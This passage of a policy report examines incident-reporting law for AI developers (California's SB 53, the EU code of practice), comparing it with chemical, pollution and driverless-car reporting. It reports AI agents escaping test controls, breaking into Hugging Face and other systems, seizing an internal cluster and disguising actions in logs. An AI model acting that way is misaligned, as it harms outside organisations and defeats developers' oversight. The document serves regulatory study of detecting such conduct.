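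The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The deception must show a material increase in the risk of harm on the scale of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. These agents worked together for days, took over part of their developer's infrastructure and attacked another company. Similar conduct could do enormous damage with a different target. But the agents had a narrow aim and obtained only limited private data. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions. SB 53 does not define the baseline for measuring the increase in risk, or how large an increase is material.

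A developer could reasonably have reported this incident under the deception part, but could also have defended not reporting it. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its full account, when there was much less public evidence of concealment. But Cal OES was already exchanging information with the company, and the agency's later statement to Mission Local gave no sign that it had changed its mind.

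### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three more cases, which it made public on July 30. Its representative, Kyla Guru, said at the hearing that an outside contractor had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access. The models got into the systems of three real organisations, whose names closely resembled those of the fictional targets in the test.

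Even a generous reading of the deception part would probably not cover these cases. The models had not broken out of anything, and Guru did not describe any attempt to deceive Anthropic. One of the models was not a frontier model, which alone would put its case outside the reporting duty. Guru suggested that lawmakers consider lowering the compute threshold for this reason.

Meta also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems. In early September, Mission Local relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not previously disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents. OpenAI has since disclosed six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

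### When the 15 days would have begun

If the Hugging Face break-in had been reportable, Cal OES might still have heard about it late. The deadline runs from the developer's discovery of the incident, and SB 53 does not define discovery. The events at OpenAI suggest at least four possible dates:

| Possible date of discovery | Report due |
|---|---|
| About May 26, when a team noticed messages and internet access | About June 10 |
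| June 27, when the security tool raised an alert | July 12 |
| July 5, when OpenAI opened a security incident | July 20 |
| July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face | August 4 |

Officials would have had a month's warning before the attack on Hugging Face if the earliest date applied, but under the latest date the report could have arrived two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement.

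The latest date is the easiest to defend legally, because in May there was no attack on Hugging Face to discover. The team had seen an agent get around its restrictions, which might or might not have been reportable deception. According to OpenAI, the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so different employees held different pieces of the evidence. A law could start the reporting period when any responsible employee knows the basic facts, or only when the company has understood them. The second rule is fairer to the company but rewards poor internal communication.

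Even the date in July is disputed. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit over the attack, says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

### The European definition

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the code of practice sets deadlines for companies that have signed it. Kodama and Chen list them by type of harm:

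| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| An incident that kills somebody | 10 days |
| Serious damage to property, the environment, people's health or their fundamental rights | 15 days |

As Kodama and Chen summarise them, these categories set no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. The break-in fits the second category fairly well, since the agents took credentials and private data from another company, and OpenAI called the event unprecedented. As a signatory, OpenAI would have had until July 25 to report, counting from July 20. Benifei's complaint that the EU had to learn of the break-in from a blog post is weak if that count is right, since the post appeared before a report was due. The complaint is stronger if OpenAI should have recognised a serious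 breach earlier.

Officials would also have learned much more from the European report than from California's form. Signatories must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They must describe the chain of events, analyze the root cause, and list the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. For this incident, a proper account of those events would have had to go back to May.

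There is a serious argument that none of these duties applied. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. If the Act doesn't cover that model, it doesn't cover an incident the model causes during testing either.

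The argument for the research exception is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model may already have been on the European market. Agents running on it copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Assembly's background paper quotes a Politico article that describes one of the two models as publicly released. The exception would also be harder to apply to the research model if it shared a pre-training run with a released one, because the Commission treats everything built on the same large run as a single model.

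The Act can require a company to give notice of a large model before training ends, which would make little sense if the Act applied only to released models. But this does not settle whether the Act covers a model that a company trains separately and keeps for its own research, which may be its most capable.

### Reporting evidence of a risk

American chemical law, by contrast, requires a company to file a substantial-risk notice when it has evidence of a risk, even if nobody has been injured. An animal study in the company's own laboratory can be enough.

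An AI rule with the same wording would require a report when a developer obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a model presents a substantial risk of serious harm. It would almost certainly have covered the events of July. An official could argue that it applied by June 26, because agents had by then obtained internet access without permission and administrator access to an internal service. Together, these suggest that the developer could not reliably contain the model. The agent's first message in May, which asked whether others had a missing file, would probably not have required a report by itself.

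This wording avoids two problems with SB 53. A developer would not have to wait for an injury before reporting, and could not withhold evidence just because it came from a test. The wording would also have covered Anthropic's three cases, where the models used basic techniques but attacked real targets.

On the other hand, a rule modelled on the chemical duty would require companies to report much more than escapes. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser during controlled tests. That is good evidence of a substantial risk if criminals obtain a similar model, so the rule might cover the results of many ordinary cybersecurity evaluations. Some of those reports would be valuable, but companies worried about penalties would probably also send results that showed little new. The rule could also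 discourage testing, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because every test might produce something to report.

### How many reports each trigger would produce

In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature explains the law's purpose and refers to informing officials promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The law's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow to serve that purpose well. Serious accidents often follow smaller failures, and most of the smaller failures that developers disclosed in 2026 injured nobody.

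Cal OES nevertheless has a point that not everything should be reportable. Lindsay told the Assembly that investigators were going through billions of agent actions. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent's misconduct counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to file hundreds of reports about one event. Cheating on tests is also common among leading models, and most of it is as simple as finding an answer on a public website, so officials would learn little from a notice about each case.

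A narrower trigger could be unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company. OpenAI has proposed a similar trigger, limited to conduct that could compromise an outsider's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The number of reports would probably be manageable. By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed roughly a dozen cases of unauthorised access between them: Hugging Face, four accounts on other services, a few accounts in other evaluations and three organisations in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI was still searching its records, however.

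The table applies each trigger to the events at OpenAI and Anthropic, assuming that the models meet any compute threshold.

| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's three cases | Trivial reports it would invite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: injury or catastrophic harm | No | No | Very few |
| SB 53: deception of the developer | Arguable | Probably not | Few, because the deception must show increased catastrophic risk |
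| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, unless the research exception applies | Possibly, if the breaches were serious | Some, from companies unsure whether a breach is serious |
| Chemical-style: evidence of substantial risk | Yes, perhaps by late June | Probably | Many, including routine test results |
| Unauthorised access to an outsider's system | Yes, by July 9, when an agent entered the application at Modal | Yes | Some, such as brief use of an exposed password |

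A trigger based on outside access is less likely to discourage evaluations than one based on test results. A developer could let its models attack test targets as aggressively as possible, and would have to report only if they reached someone else's systems. But this trigger would miss events inside the company. The agents' capture of an OpenAI research cluster would not by itself require a report, although a model that can take over its developer's infrastructure is an obvious concern. A second trigger could cover a model that gains administrator access its developer did not grant, with an exception for systems built as targets. California could also require one report per connected series of events, regardless of how many agents take part.

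Either trigger would still depend on what the developer notices. Anthropic found its three cases only because it searched its old logs after OpenAI's disclosure. A duty that begins with "discovering" an incident does not require a company to look for one, and having to report whatever it found would give the company another reason not to look.

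## What a regulator can infer when no report comes

If Cal OES receives no incident report from a developer for three months, its officials might conclude that the developer had no serious incident. But there are four possible explanations:

- Nothing serious happened.
- Something happened, but the developer did not detect it. Anthropic learned that its models had entered three organisations' systems only when it searched its old logs.
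- The developer detected the event but judged that the law did not require a report. Cal OES itself took this view of the break-in at Hugging Face.
- The developer knew that it had to report the event and concealed it.

A missing report is easier to interpret when reports are due regularly. Every large developer must send California regular summaries of internal use, so the state can easily tell when one is missing. But an incident report is due only if there is an incident, and often only the company can know whether there was one.

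In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. KQED pointed out at the time that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not show that they had avoided similar failures. Meta has since made a similar disclosure.

### How much silence should lower the estimate

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular developer will have a serious incident in a given quarter. "Serious" here means serious in the official's opinion, whether or not the event fits the legal definition. If there is an incident, the developer has a 0.7 chance of detecting it. If the developer detects it, there is a 0.5 chance that it judges the incident reportable, and if it does, a 0.8 chance that it files the report. The chance that a serious incident leads to a report is therefore:

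0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28

In 1,000 such quarters, the official could expect the following:

| What happens | Quarters | Does a report arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| No serious incident | 700 | No |
| Incident, not detected | 90 | No |
| Incident detected, judged not reportable | 105 | No |
| Incident judged reportable, report withheld | 21 | No |
| Incident reported | 84 | Yes |

No report arrives in 916 of these quarters, and 216 of those 916 include a serious incident. After a quarter with no report, the official should therefore put the chance that an incident occurred at 216 ÷ 916, or about 24%, which is only six percentage points below the original estimate.

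This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If p is the chance of an incident before the quarter and r is the share of incidents that companies report, then:

chance of an incident after silence = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

A regulator could infer much more from silence if companies reported 81% of serious incidents. That could happen if companies detected 90% of these incidents, the law clearly covered all the detected ones, and companies filed 90% of the reports they owed. The estimate would then fall from 30% to about 7.5%.

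The official can also compare the effect of fixing one problem at a time:

| Change to the example | Share of incidents reported | Chance of an incident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 24% |
| Companies file every report they believe they owe | 35% | 22% |
| Companies detect every incident | 40% | 20% |
| Companies judge every detected incident reportable | 56% | 16% |

In this example, making companies completely honest helps less than either of the other changes, because companies conceal only 21 of the 216 unreported incidents and judge 105 not reportable. The order could change with other numbers, but the official should not assume that dishonesty is the main reason for missing reports.

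A simple count of reports can also be misleading. If two developers each have a 30% chance of a serious incident every quarter, but one reports 81% of its incidents and the other reports 28%, the first will report in about 24% of quarters and the second in about 8%. An official who ranked the companies by number of reports would conclude that the second was about three times as safe, when it was only worse at noticing or reporting its incidents.

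A long period without reports from anyone in the industry can be evidence that the notification duty is not working. Suppose there are five developers like these, and their incidents are independent of one another. The chance that the agency receives no reports in a year is 17% if they report 28% of incidents, and about 0.4% if they report 81%. After a year without reports, the agency should suspect either that incidents are much rarer than expected or that companies are not reporting most of them.

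All of this applies best to events that outsiders cannot see. If an AI system shut down a hospital, the hospital would tell officials, so the absence of news would be fairly reassuring. Similarly, Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers before OpenAI knew where it had come from. But when a model takes over a computer cluster inside its developer's own network, no victim outside the company will notice.

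### What chemical companies had not reported

An agency rarely has good estimates of these chances, because it cannot count the reports it never received. In 1991 EPA found a way to estimate them roughly. It invited chemical companies to search their files for substantial-risk notices they should have sent earlier, and offered limited penalties to those that came forward. To take part, companies registered and signed a standard agreement, which EPA published that February as *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991).

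A company paid $15,000 for each overdue study of effects on humans and $6,000 for any other overdue study, up to a total of $1 million. Outside the programme, the maximum penalty was $25,000 for each day of a violation, so a study that was one year late could in theory cost $9.1 million. The cap also gave companies an incentive to be thorough, since one with only animal studies to report would reach it at the 167th and pay nothing for any others.

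Companies sent EPA more than 10,000 overdue studies and reports, several times as many as it had received under the same duty in the previous 14 years.

Some of those studies probably did not have to be reported. Companies had long complained that "substantial risk" was vague, and a company that was unsure about a study might well pay $6,000 to be safe, or add it at no extra charge once it had reached the cap. But even if only half of the late studies qualified, companies had been filing well under half of what they owed. The number does not show how much of the backlog came from concealment and how much from a narrow reading of the law.

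The audit did not bring out everything that companies had failed to report. In 1981 DuPont found PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, in the blood of pregnant workers at a West Virginia plant, and had evidence that the chemical had passed from at least one of them to her fetus. DuPont later found PFOA in local drinking water. EPA learned of the blood results in 2001, from a lawyer who represented people living near the plant.

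EPA accused DuPont of failing to report a substantial risk. In December 2005 the company agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, which EPA called its largest civil administrative penalty under any federal environmental law, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. DuPont did not admit breaking the law and had maintained that it did not have to report the information, so the case does not establish deliberate concealment. But a company can evidently hold important evidence for 20 years without the agency learning of it, and the evidence may come out only because somebody sues over something else.

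EPA penalises companies for missing reports. Its largest penalty under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2025 was $700,000, according to National Law Review's *EPA, NGOs Continue Aggressive TSCA Enforcement* (2025). EPA alleged that the company had failed to report 334 imported chemicals for the 2024 reporting cycle, so the penalty was about $2,100 per chemical. The penalties in three similar cases were $415,000, $393,000 and $112,155.

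These cases are evidence that companies can miss even routine reports with a fixed schedule and little room for interpretation. They don't show that anyone hid a danger, since the duty was to report periodically the chemicals that a company makes or imports. The omissions are still a problem for EPA, because it needs to know which chemicals are in the country before it can judge how many people they might reach.

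### Reports that leave out the worst part

A company can also file on time and leave out the most important fact. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report serious crashes quickly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency. Its first report described the collision but not the dragging, which Cruise staff already knew about. This made the crash look like one that a human driver had caused and that the taxi could hardly have avoided. The dragging showed that the taxi could fail to recognise that a person was underneath it.

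Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay the agency $1.5 million. In November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, under a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. That admission is much stronger evidence of a misleading report than an unresolved lawsuit.

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR over premerger filings for at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. It alleged that KKR had altered some documents before submitting them, left out others that the law required, and in some cases not filed at all. KKR denied wrongdoing and sued the department the same day.

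If the accusations are true, altered documents may be worse for the agencies than missing ones. An official who notices that a market study is missing can ask for it, but may not notice that an executive has removed the sentences about competition from a study.

California's incident reports could have the same problem. A developer could truthfully write on the state's short form that a model had gained access to an outside server, but not mention that it had forged credentials or that staff had seen warning signs a month earlier.

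### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls. The suit grew out of the attack on Hugging Face, but it also concerns incidents that the public had not heard about. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

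California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the 80, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That would leave at least 53 that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators but not to the public. Some news reports gave the impression that it had kept all 80 secret.

If these figures are right, OpenAI told the public about roughly a third of the incidents it knew of. That fraction doesn't measure how many it reported to Cal OES under SB 53, which covers only certain events. The 80 cases also exclude any that OpenAI has not detected, and they may range in seriousness from an agent that briefly reached the internet to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the known attacks reached databases of widely used software code, public information websites and foreign government databases of sensitive health information.

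The complaint lists two legal claims:

- Unfair competition. California prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies.
- Public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on computers connected to the internet, and wants a court to order the company to remove that danger.

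Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53. Suing OpenAI for failing to report the attack would have been awkward, since Cal OES had already said no report was due. SB 53 also requires large developers to keep the promises in their published frameworks, which might have offered another route. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) describes an allegation of this kind, that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring called for in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. But the state chose to base its case on older and broader laws. The ban on "unlawful" practices can also let the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

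Under the unfair competition law, the state can seek up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, which could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

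Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has told investigators. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. His complaint accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of responding mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. Pusateri also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

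According to J News Network's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing controls* (2026), Pusateri said that since July OpenAI had published its own technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying and disclosing misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI had not yet filed a response in court, and no judge had ruled on the allegations.

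Even if OpenAI wins, the suit is useful evidence about what a regulator can infer when it receives no reports. OpenAI gave the figure of 80 incidents to the attorney general's office during an investigation that followed a very public attack, not in an incident report under SB 53. Most of those incidents probably injured nobody. If so, OpenAI may have had no duty to report them, and Cal OES could have received no reports while every company obeyed the law.

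The number also complicates OpenAI's defence that other companies have the same problem. If they do, officials should expect unreported incidents at those companies too. Pusateri's statement gives officials a reason to ask the companies, but it doesn't show that any of them has a similar number.

### When it pays to report

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explained why a government might reward people for reporting their own violations in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, a person who has broken the law can either confess and pay a fixed penalty, or say nothing and risk a larger one. Someone who cares only about the expected cost will confess if:

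penalty for confessing < chance of detection × penalty for silence

Suppose the government catches 20% of violators and fines them $1 million. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $200,000. If the government fines those who confess $190,000, every violator should confess. Breaking the law still costs almost as much as before, so the rule deters nearly as well, and the government no longer has to investigate those who confess. Confessing also removes the risk of a $1 million fine, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

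But the government has to keep looking for violators who stay silent. If it stops, violators are less likely to be caught, so they have less reason to confess.

EPA's 1991 programme fits this model well. A study that was a year overdue could cost a company a theoretical maximum of $9.1 million in penalties, so paying $6,000 made sense if the chance of detection was higher than about one in 1,500. Real penalties were usually far lower. At a more realistic $100,000, paying made sense if the company thought the chance of detection was at least 6%. Companies may delay future reports, however, if they expect another such offer. EPA now has a standing policy that can reduce penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations, which gives them less reason to wait for a special programme.

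An AI incident differs from a violation in Kaplow and Shavell's model because a developer may have done nothing illegal before the reporting deadline passes. SB 53 does not fine a company simply for having a critical safety incident. But after a report, officials may investigate, customers may leave if the news gets out, and the company may have to delay a model. A developer that thinks only about money will compare the cost of these consequences with the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of detection.

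SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to report, make certain false statements about catastrophic risk, or break their own published frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A smaller frontier developer does not face this penalty if it fails to report an incident.

The maximum fine of $1 million is very little for the largest companies. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. If a developer of this size saw a 1% chance that reporting an incident would cost it one day's revenue, the expected cost of reporting would be about $1.8 million. On this calculation, it would do better to stay silent even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine.

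SB 53's fine would give developers more reason to report late if it grew with time. Companies that broke the premerger filing rules in 2025 could be fined up to $53,088 a day, or more than $19 million for a full year, so a company that had missed the deadline had a reason to file late rather than never. SB 53 sets its maximum per violation. Unless a court treats continued silence as a series of violations, a developer that has missed the 15-day deadline faces little additional penalty for waiting.

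Companies also have reasons to report besides fines. Cruise's penalties for misleading the federal government came to $2 million, but California suspended its permits to run driverless cars three weeks after the crash, partly because officials believed the company had withheld information. An AI developer could similarly lose customers or government contracts, or be sued by people who were hurt. Its employees may also refuse to hide something dangerous. These pressures are probably stronger than SB 53's fine, but they are weakest when nobody outside the company is likely to discover the incident.

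Raising the fine would therefore help mainly with two of the explanations for silence. A company would be less willing to conceal an event it knew to be reportable, and it might report doubtful cases to be safe. A larger fine would do nothing about incidents the company never noticed, and it could make some companies less keen to look for them. In the earlier example, suppose a heavy fine led companies to file every report they believed they owed, but also to cut back on monitoring, so that they detected 50% of incidents instead of 70%. The share of incidents reported would fall from 28% to 25%.

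## Checking reports against other evidence

A fine for failing to report or reporting falsely only matters if the agency has some chance of finding out. It will learn little about violations from the company's own reports, so it needs other evidence, which for AI can come from roughly five sources. Victims can describe attacks that reached them. Outside auditors can examine a company's records, usually at the company's invitation. Employees know what their colleagues saw and when they saw it. Suppliers of chips, electricity and cloud computing keep records of what they sold. Instruments can sometimes measure an activity directly, as an air monitor measures pollution.

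It matters a lot how far the evidence depends on the company, since a company that is lying can make its own figures agree.

### Factories that estimate their own pollution

American factories have reported their own toxic emissions for nearly forty years, so researchers have had time to check the reports. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which EPA publishes, in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 2,000 people. The rule applies to factories with at least ten full-time employees. A factory must report its yearly releases of each listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds.

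Factories do not have to measure anything for the inventory. If they do not already have suitable measurements, EPA tells them to make "reasonable estimates".

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that factories reported with the concentrations that EPA's own monitors measured. The factories reported large drops, but the monitors did not always show similar ones. The mismatch doesn't prove that any particular factory lied, since a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report.

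Their second test looked for signs that factories had invented their numbers. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected shares:

share of figures whose first digit is d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of figures should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make numbers up tend to spread the first digits too evenly. De Marchi and Hamilton expected factories' emissions reports to follow this pattern where the monitor readings also had mostly low first digits. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit the pattern, which suggests that factories were not estimating those emissions accurately.

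Later results are more favourable to the factories. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, also used Benford's law and found that reporting had become more accurate. Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024), in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*, found that reported releases follow the law and concluded that this validates the data. That conclusion is too strong, because the figures would still follow Benford's law if every factory reported exactly half of its true emissions.

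Physical measurement can catch this kind of error. Song (2025), a ProPublica reporter, found in official records that air monitors at coke manufacturers, chemical plants and other sites measured far higher emissions than the companies had estimated. The Trump administration has halted rules that would have required more than 130 plants to install such monitors. Reports can also overstate emissions. ProPublica once investigated some alarming figures in the inventory and found that they were wrong.

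EPA checks the reports it receives. For example, it contacts factories that report identical releases several years in a row, or that have a lot of a volatile chemical on site but report hardly any air emissions. It also compares the inventory with a national air pollution database. But that database draws partly on reports from the same factories, so the comparison is better at finding inconsistent reports than dishonest ones.

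A more independent check is to divide reported pollution by a figure the factory does not report to the inventory. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers (PRTRs) as a Cornerstone* describes a preliminary attempt that combines coal-fired power plants' reported mercury emissions with separate data on the plants' activity. Regulators could ask a plant to explain why it reports much less mercury per unit of activity than similar plants.

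California could not apply the digit test to AI developers, because it has only a few large ones and their summaries of internal use do not have to include any numbers.

### When the reports are accurate and the trend is wrong

Suppose a Massachusetts factory cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds a year to 9,500. That is below the state's 10,000-pound reporting threshold, so the factory stops reporting, and anyone adding up the reports will conclude that its releases have fallen to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how much of the state's apparent progress came about this way.

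Bennear could do this because Massachusetts collects more than the federal inventory does. Its factories must report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release, and a factory that stops reporting a chemical can answer an optional question about why. According to an earlier draft of the study, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), factories stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times between 1990 and 1999. In about a third of these cases the factory answered the question, and in two-thirds of those it said that it still used the chemical, in amounts below the reporting threshold. When a factory didn't answer, Bennear predicted the reason from the amount it had been using, its past releases, its industry and the year.

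Nobody knows what these factories released after they stopped reporting, so she tried three assumptions:

| Releases of a chemical after its use fell below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Declined at the average rate for factories still reporting | 36% |
| Stayed at the last reported level | 31% |

Anyone who adds up the inventory's reports makes the first assumption. If the last assumption is right, the threshold caused 23 of the 54 percentage points of decline, or roughly 40%. The share drops to about 15% when counting only factories that gave falling below the threshold as their reason.

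Some evidence supports the idea that a factory's releases stay at the last reported level, though it sounds extreme. In 287 cases, a factory dropped below the threshold and later came back above it. Its releases were then 796 pounds higher on average than in its last report before the drop, although factories that come back may be unusual.

Comparisons between factories suffered even more. When Bennear sorted them into four equal groups by pollution, up to 45% were in the wrong group.

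The problem in Massachusetts came to light through a question that took almost no effort to ask. An auditor who checked every report there might have found nothing false. Cal OES could ask the same question of any developer whose quarterly summaries stop arriving.

### What outside investigators saw at OpenAI

After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days between July 29 and August 16, 2026. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. It is 91 pages and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR took no payment, but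 its analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. It told METR that on June 26 a model first gained administrator access to the internal service where the agents exchanged messages, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. These reasons are plausible, but the dates exclude the first warning signs in May and the agents' later capture of an OpenAI research cluster.

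The two sides also agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and why. The investigators agreed not to examine:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were any good;
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the terms. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their findings.

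METR's test of whether it had the full record may be the most useful part for a regulator. OpenAI had provided messages that agents left for one another and transcripts of what individual agents did. On the second visit, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

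Without this test, the investigators might have based their conclusions on less than a third of the evidence and not known how much was missing. Both sets of records still came from OpenAI, but it would be hard to remove an episode from one without leaving traces in the other.

Other weaknesses were harder to fix. METR could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The investigators caught GPT-5.6 Sol making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

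METR still added a good deal to the company's account. It counted the agents involved and established that they had organised large joint projects. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was graded, and less to steal its answers. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions in the record, in what looked like small trials. METR also looked for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside work informed its own analysis. OpenAI had also brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings.

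METR could not tell officials when OpenAI's staff had understood that something was wrong. Under SB 53 the reporting deadline runs from discovery, so that timing may be the most important fact for a regulator. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who praised the report but noted that it hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

METR has asked for much deeper access in future cases. It wants to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

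### Who revealed what

The table shows how the main facts about OpenAI's incidents became public.

| Fact | Who made it public | When (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | July 16 |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI | July 21 |
| Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Early August |
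| About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and some had disguised their actions in the record | METR and Redwood, alongside OpenAI's own report | August 26 |
| OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters | Early September |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, as it had admitted to investigators | California's lawsuit | November 16 |

OpenAI disclosed two of these facts itself, and a third fact came from access it had provided. The other three came from a victim, journalists and a state investigation. Hugging Face's evidence was the earliest and did not depend on OpenAI, but Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack, so establishing what had happened required records from both companies.

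### Chips, electricity and cloud records

Suppliers' records are more promising for checking a training run than an incident, because a large run needs a great deal of equipment and power. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations takes 29 days on 100,000 H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster needs 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes, and uses some 97,000 megawatt-hours over the run. A company could not easily hide that much power use from its electricity supplier.

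Sales records limit how much computing a company can plausibly claim to have done. With only 20,000 of these chips at the same efficiency, the run would take about 145 days. If a company with no other chips claimed to have finished it in a month, officials would know something was wrong.

However, a company trying to avoid a notification duty would want to understate its computation, and the records are much weaker evidence of that. At full speed for 29 days, the 100,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose the company performed 1.1 × 10^26 and declared 9.5 × 10^25, just under California's threshold. The chips would have run at 44% of their peak speed, while the declared figure would imply 38%. Both are believable, and a regulator could not tell from the electricity bill which was right.

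An electricity meter reading does not show what the chips were doing. The same reading could come from a month spent training one large model, training four smaller ones, or answering customers' questions.

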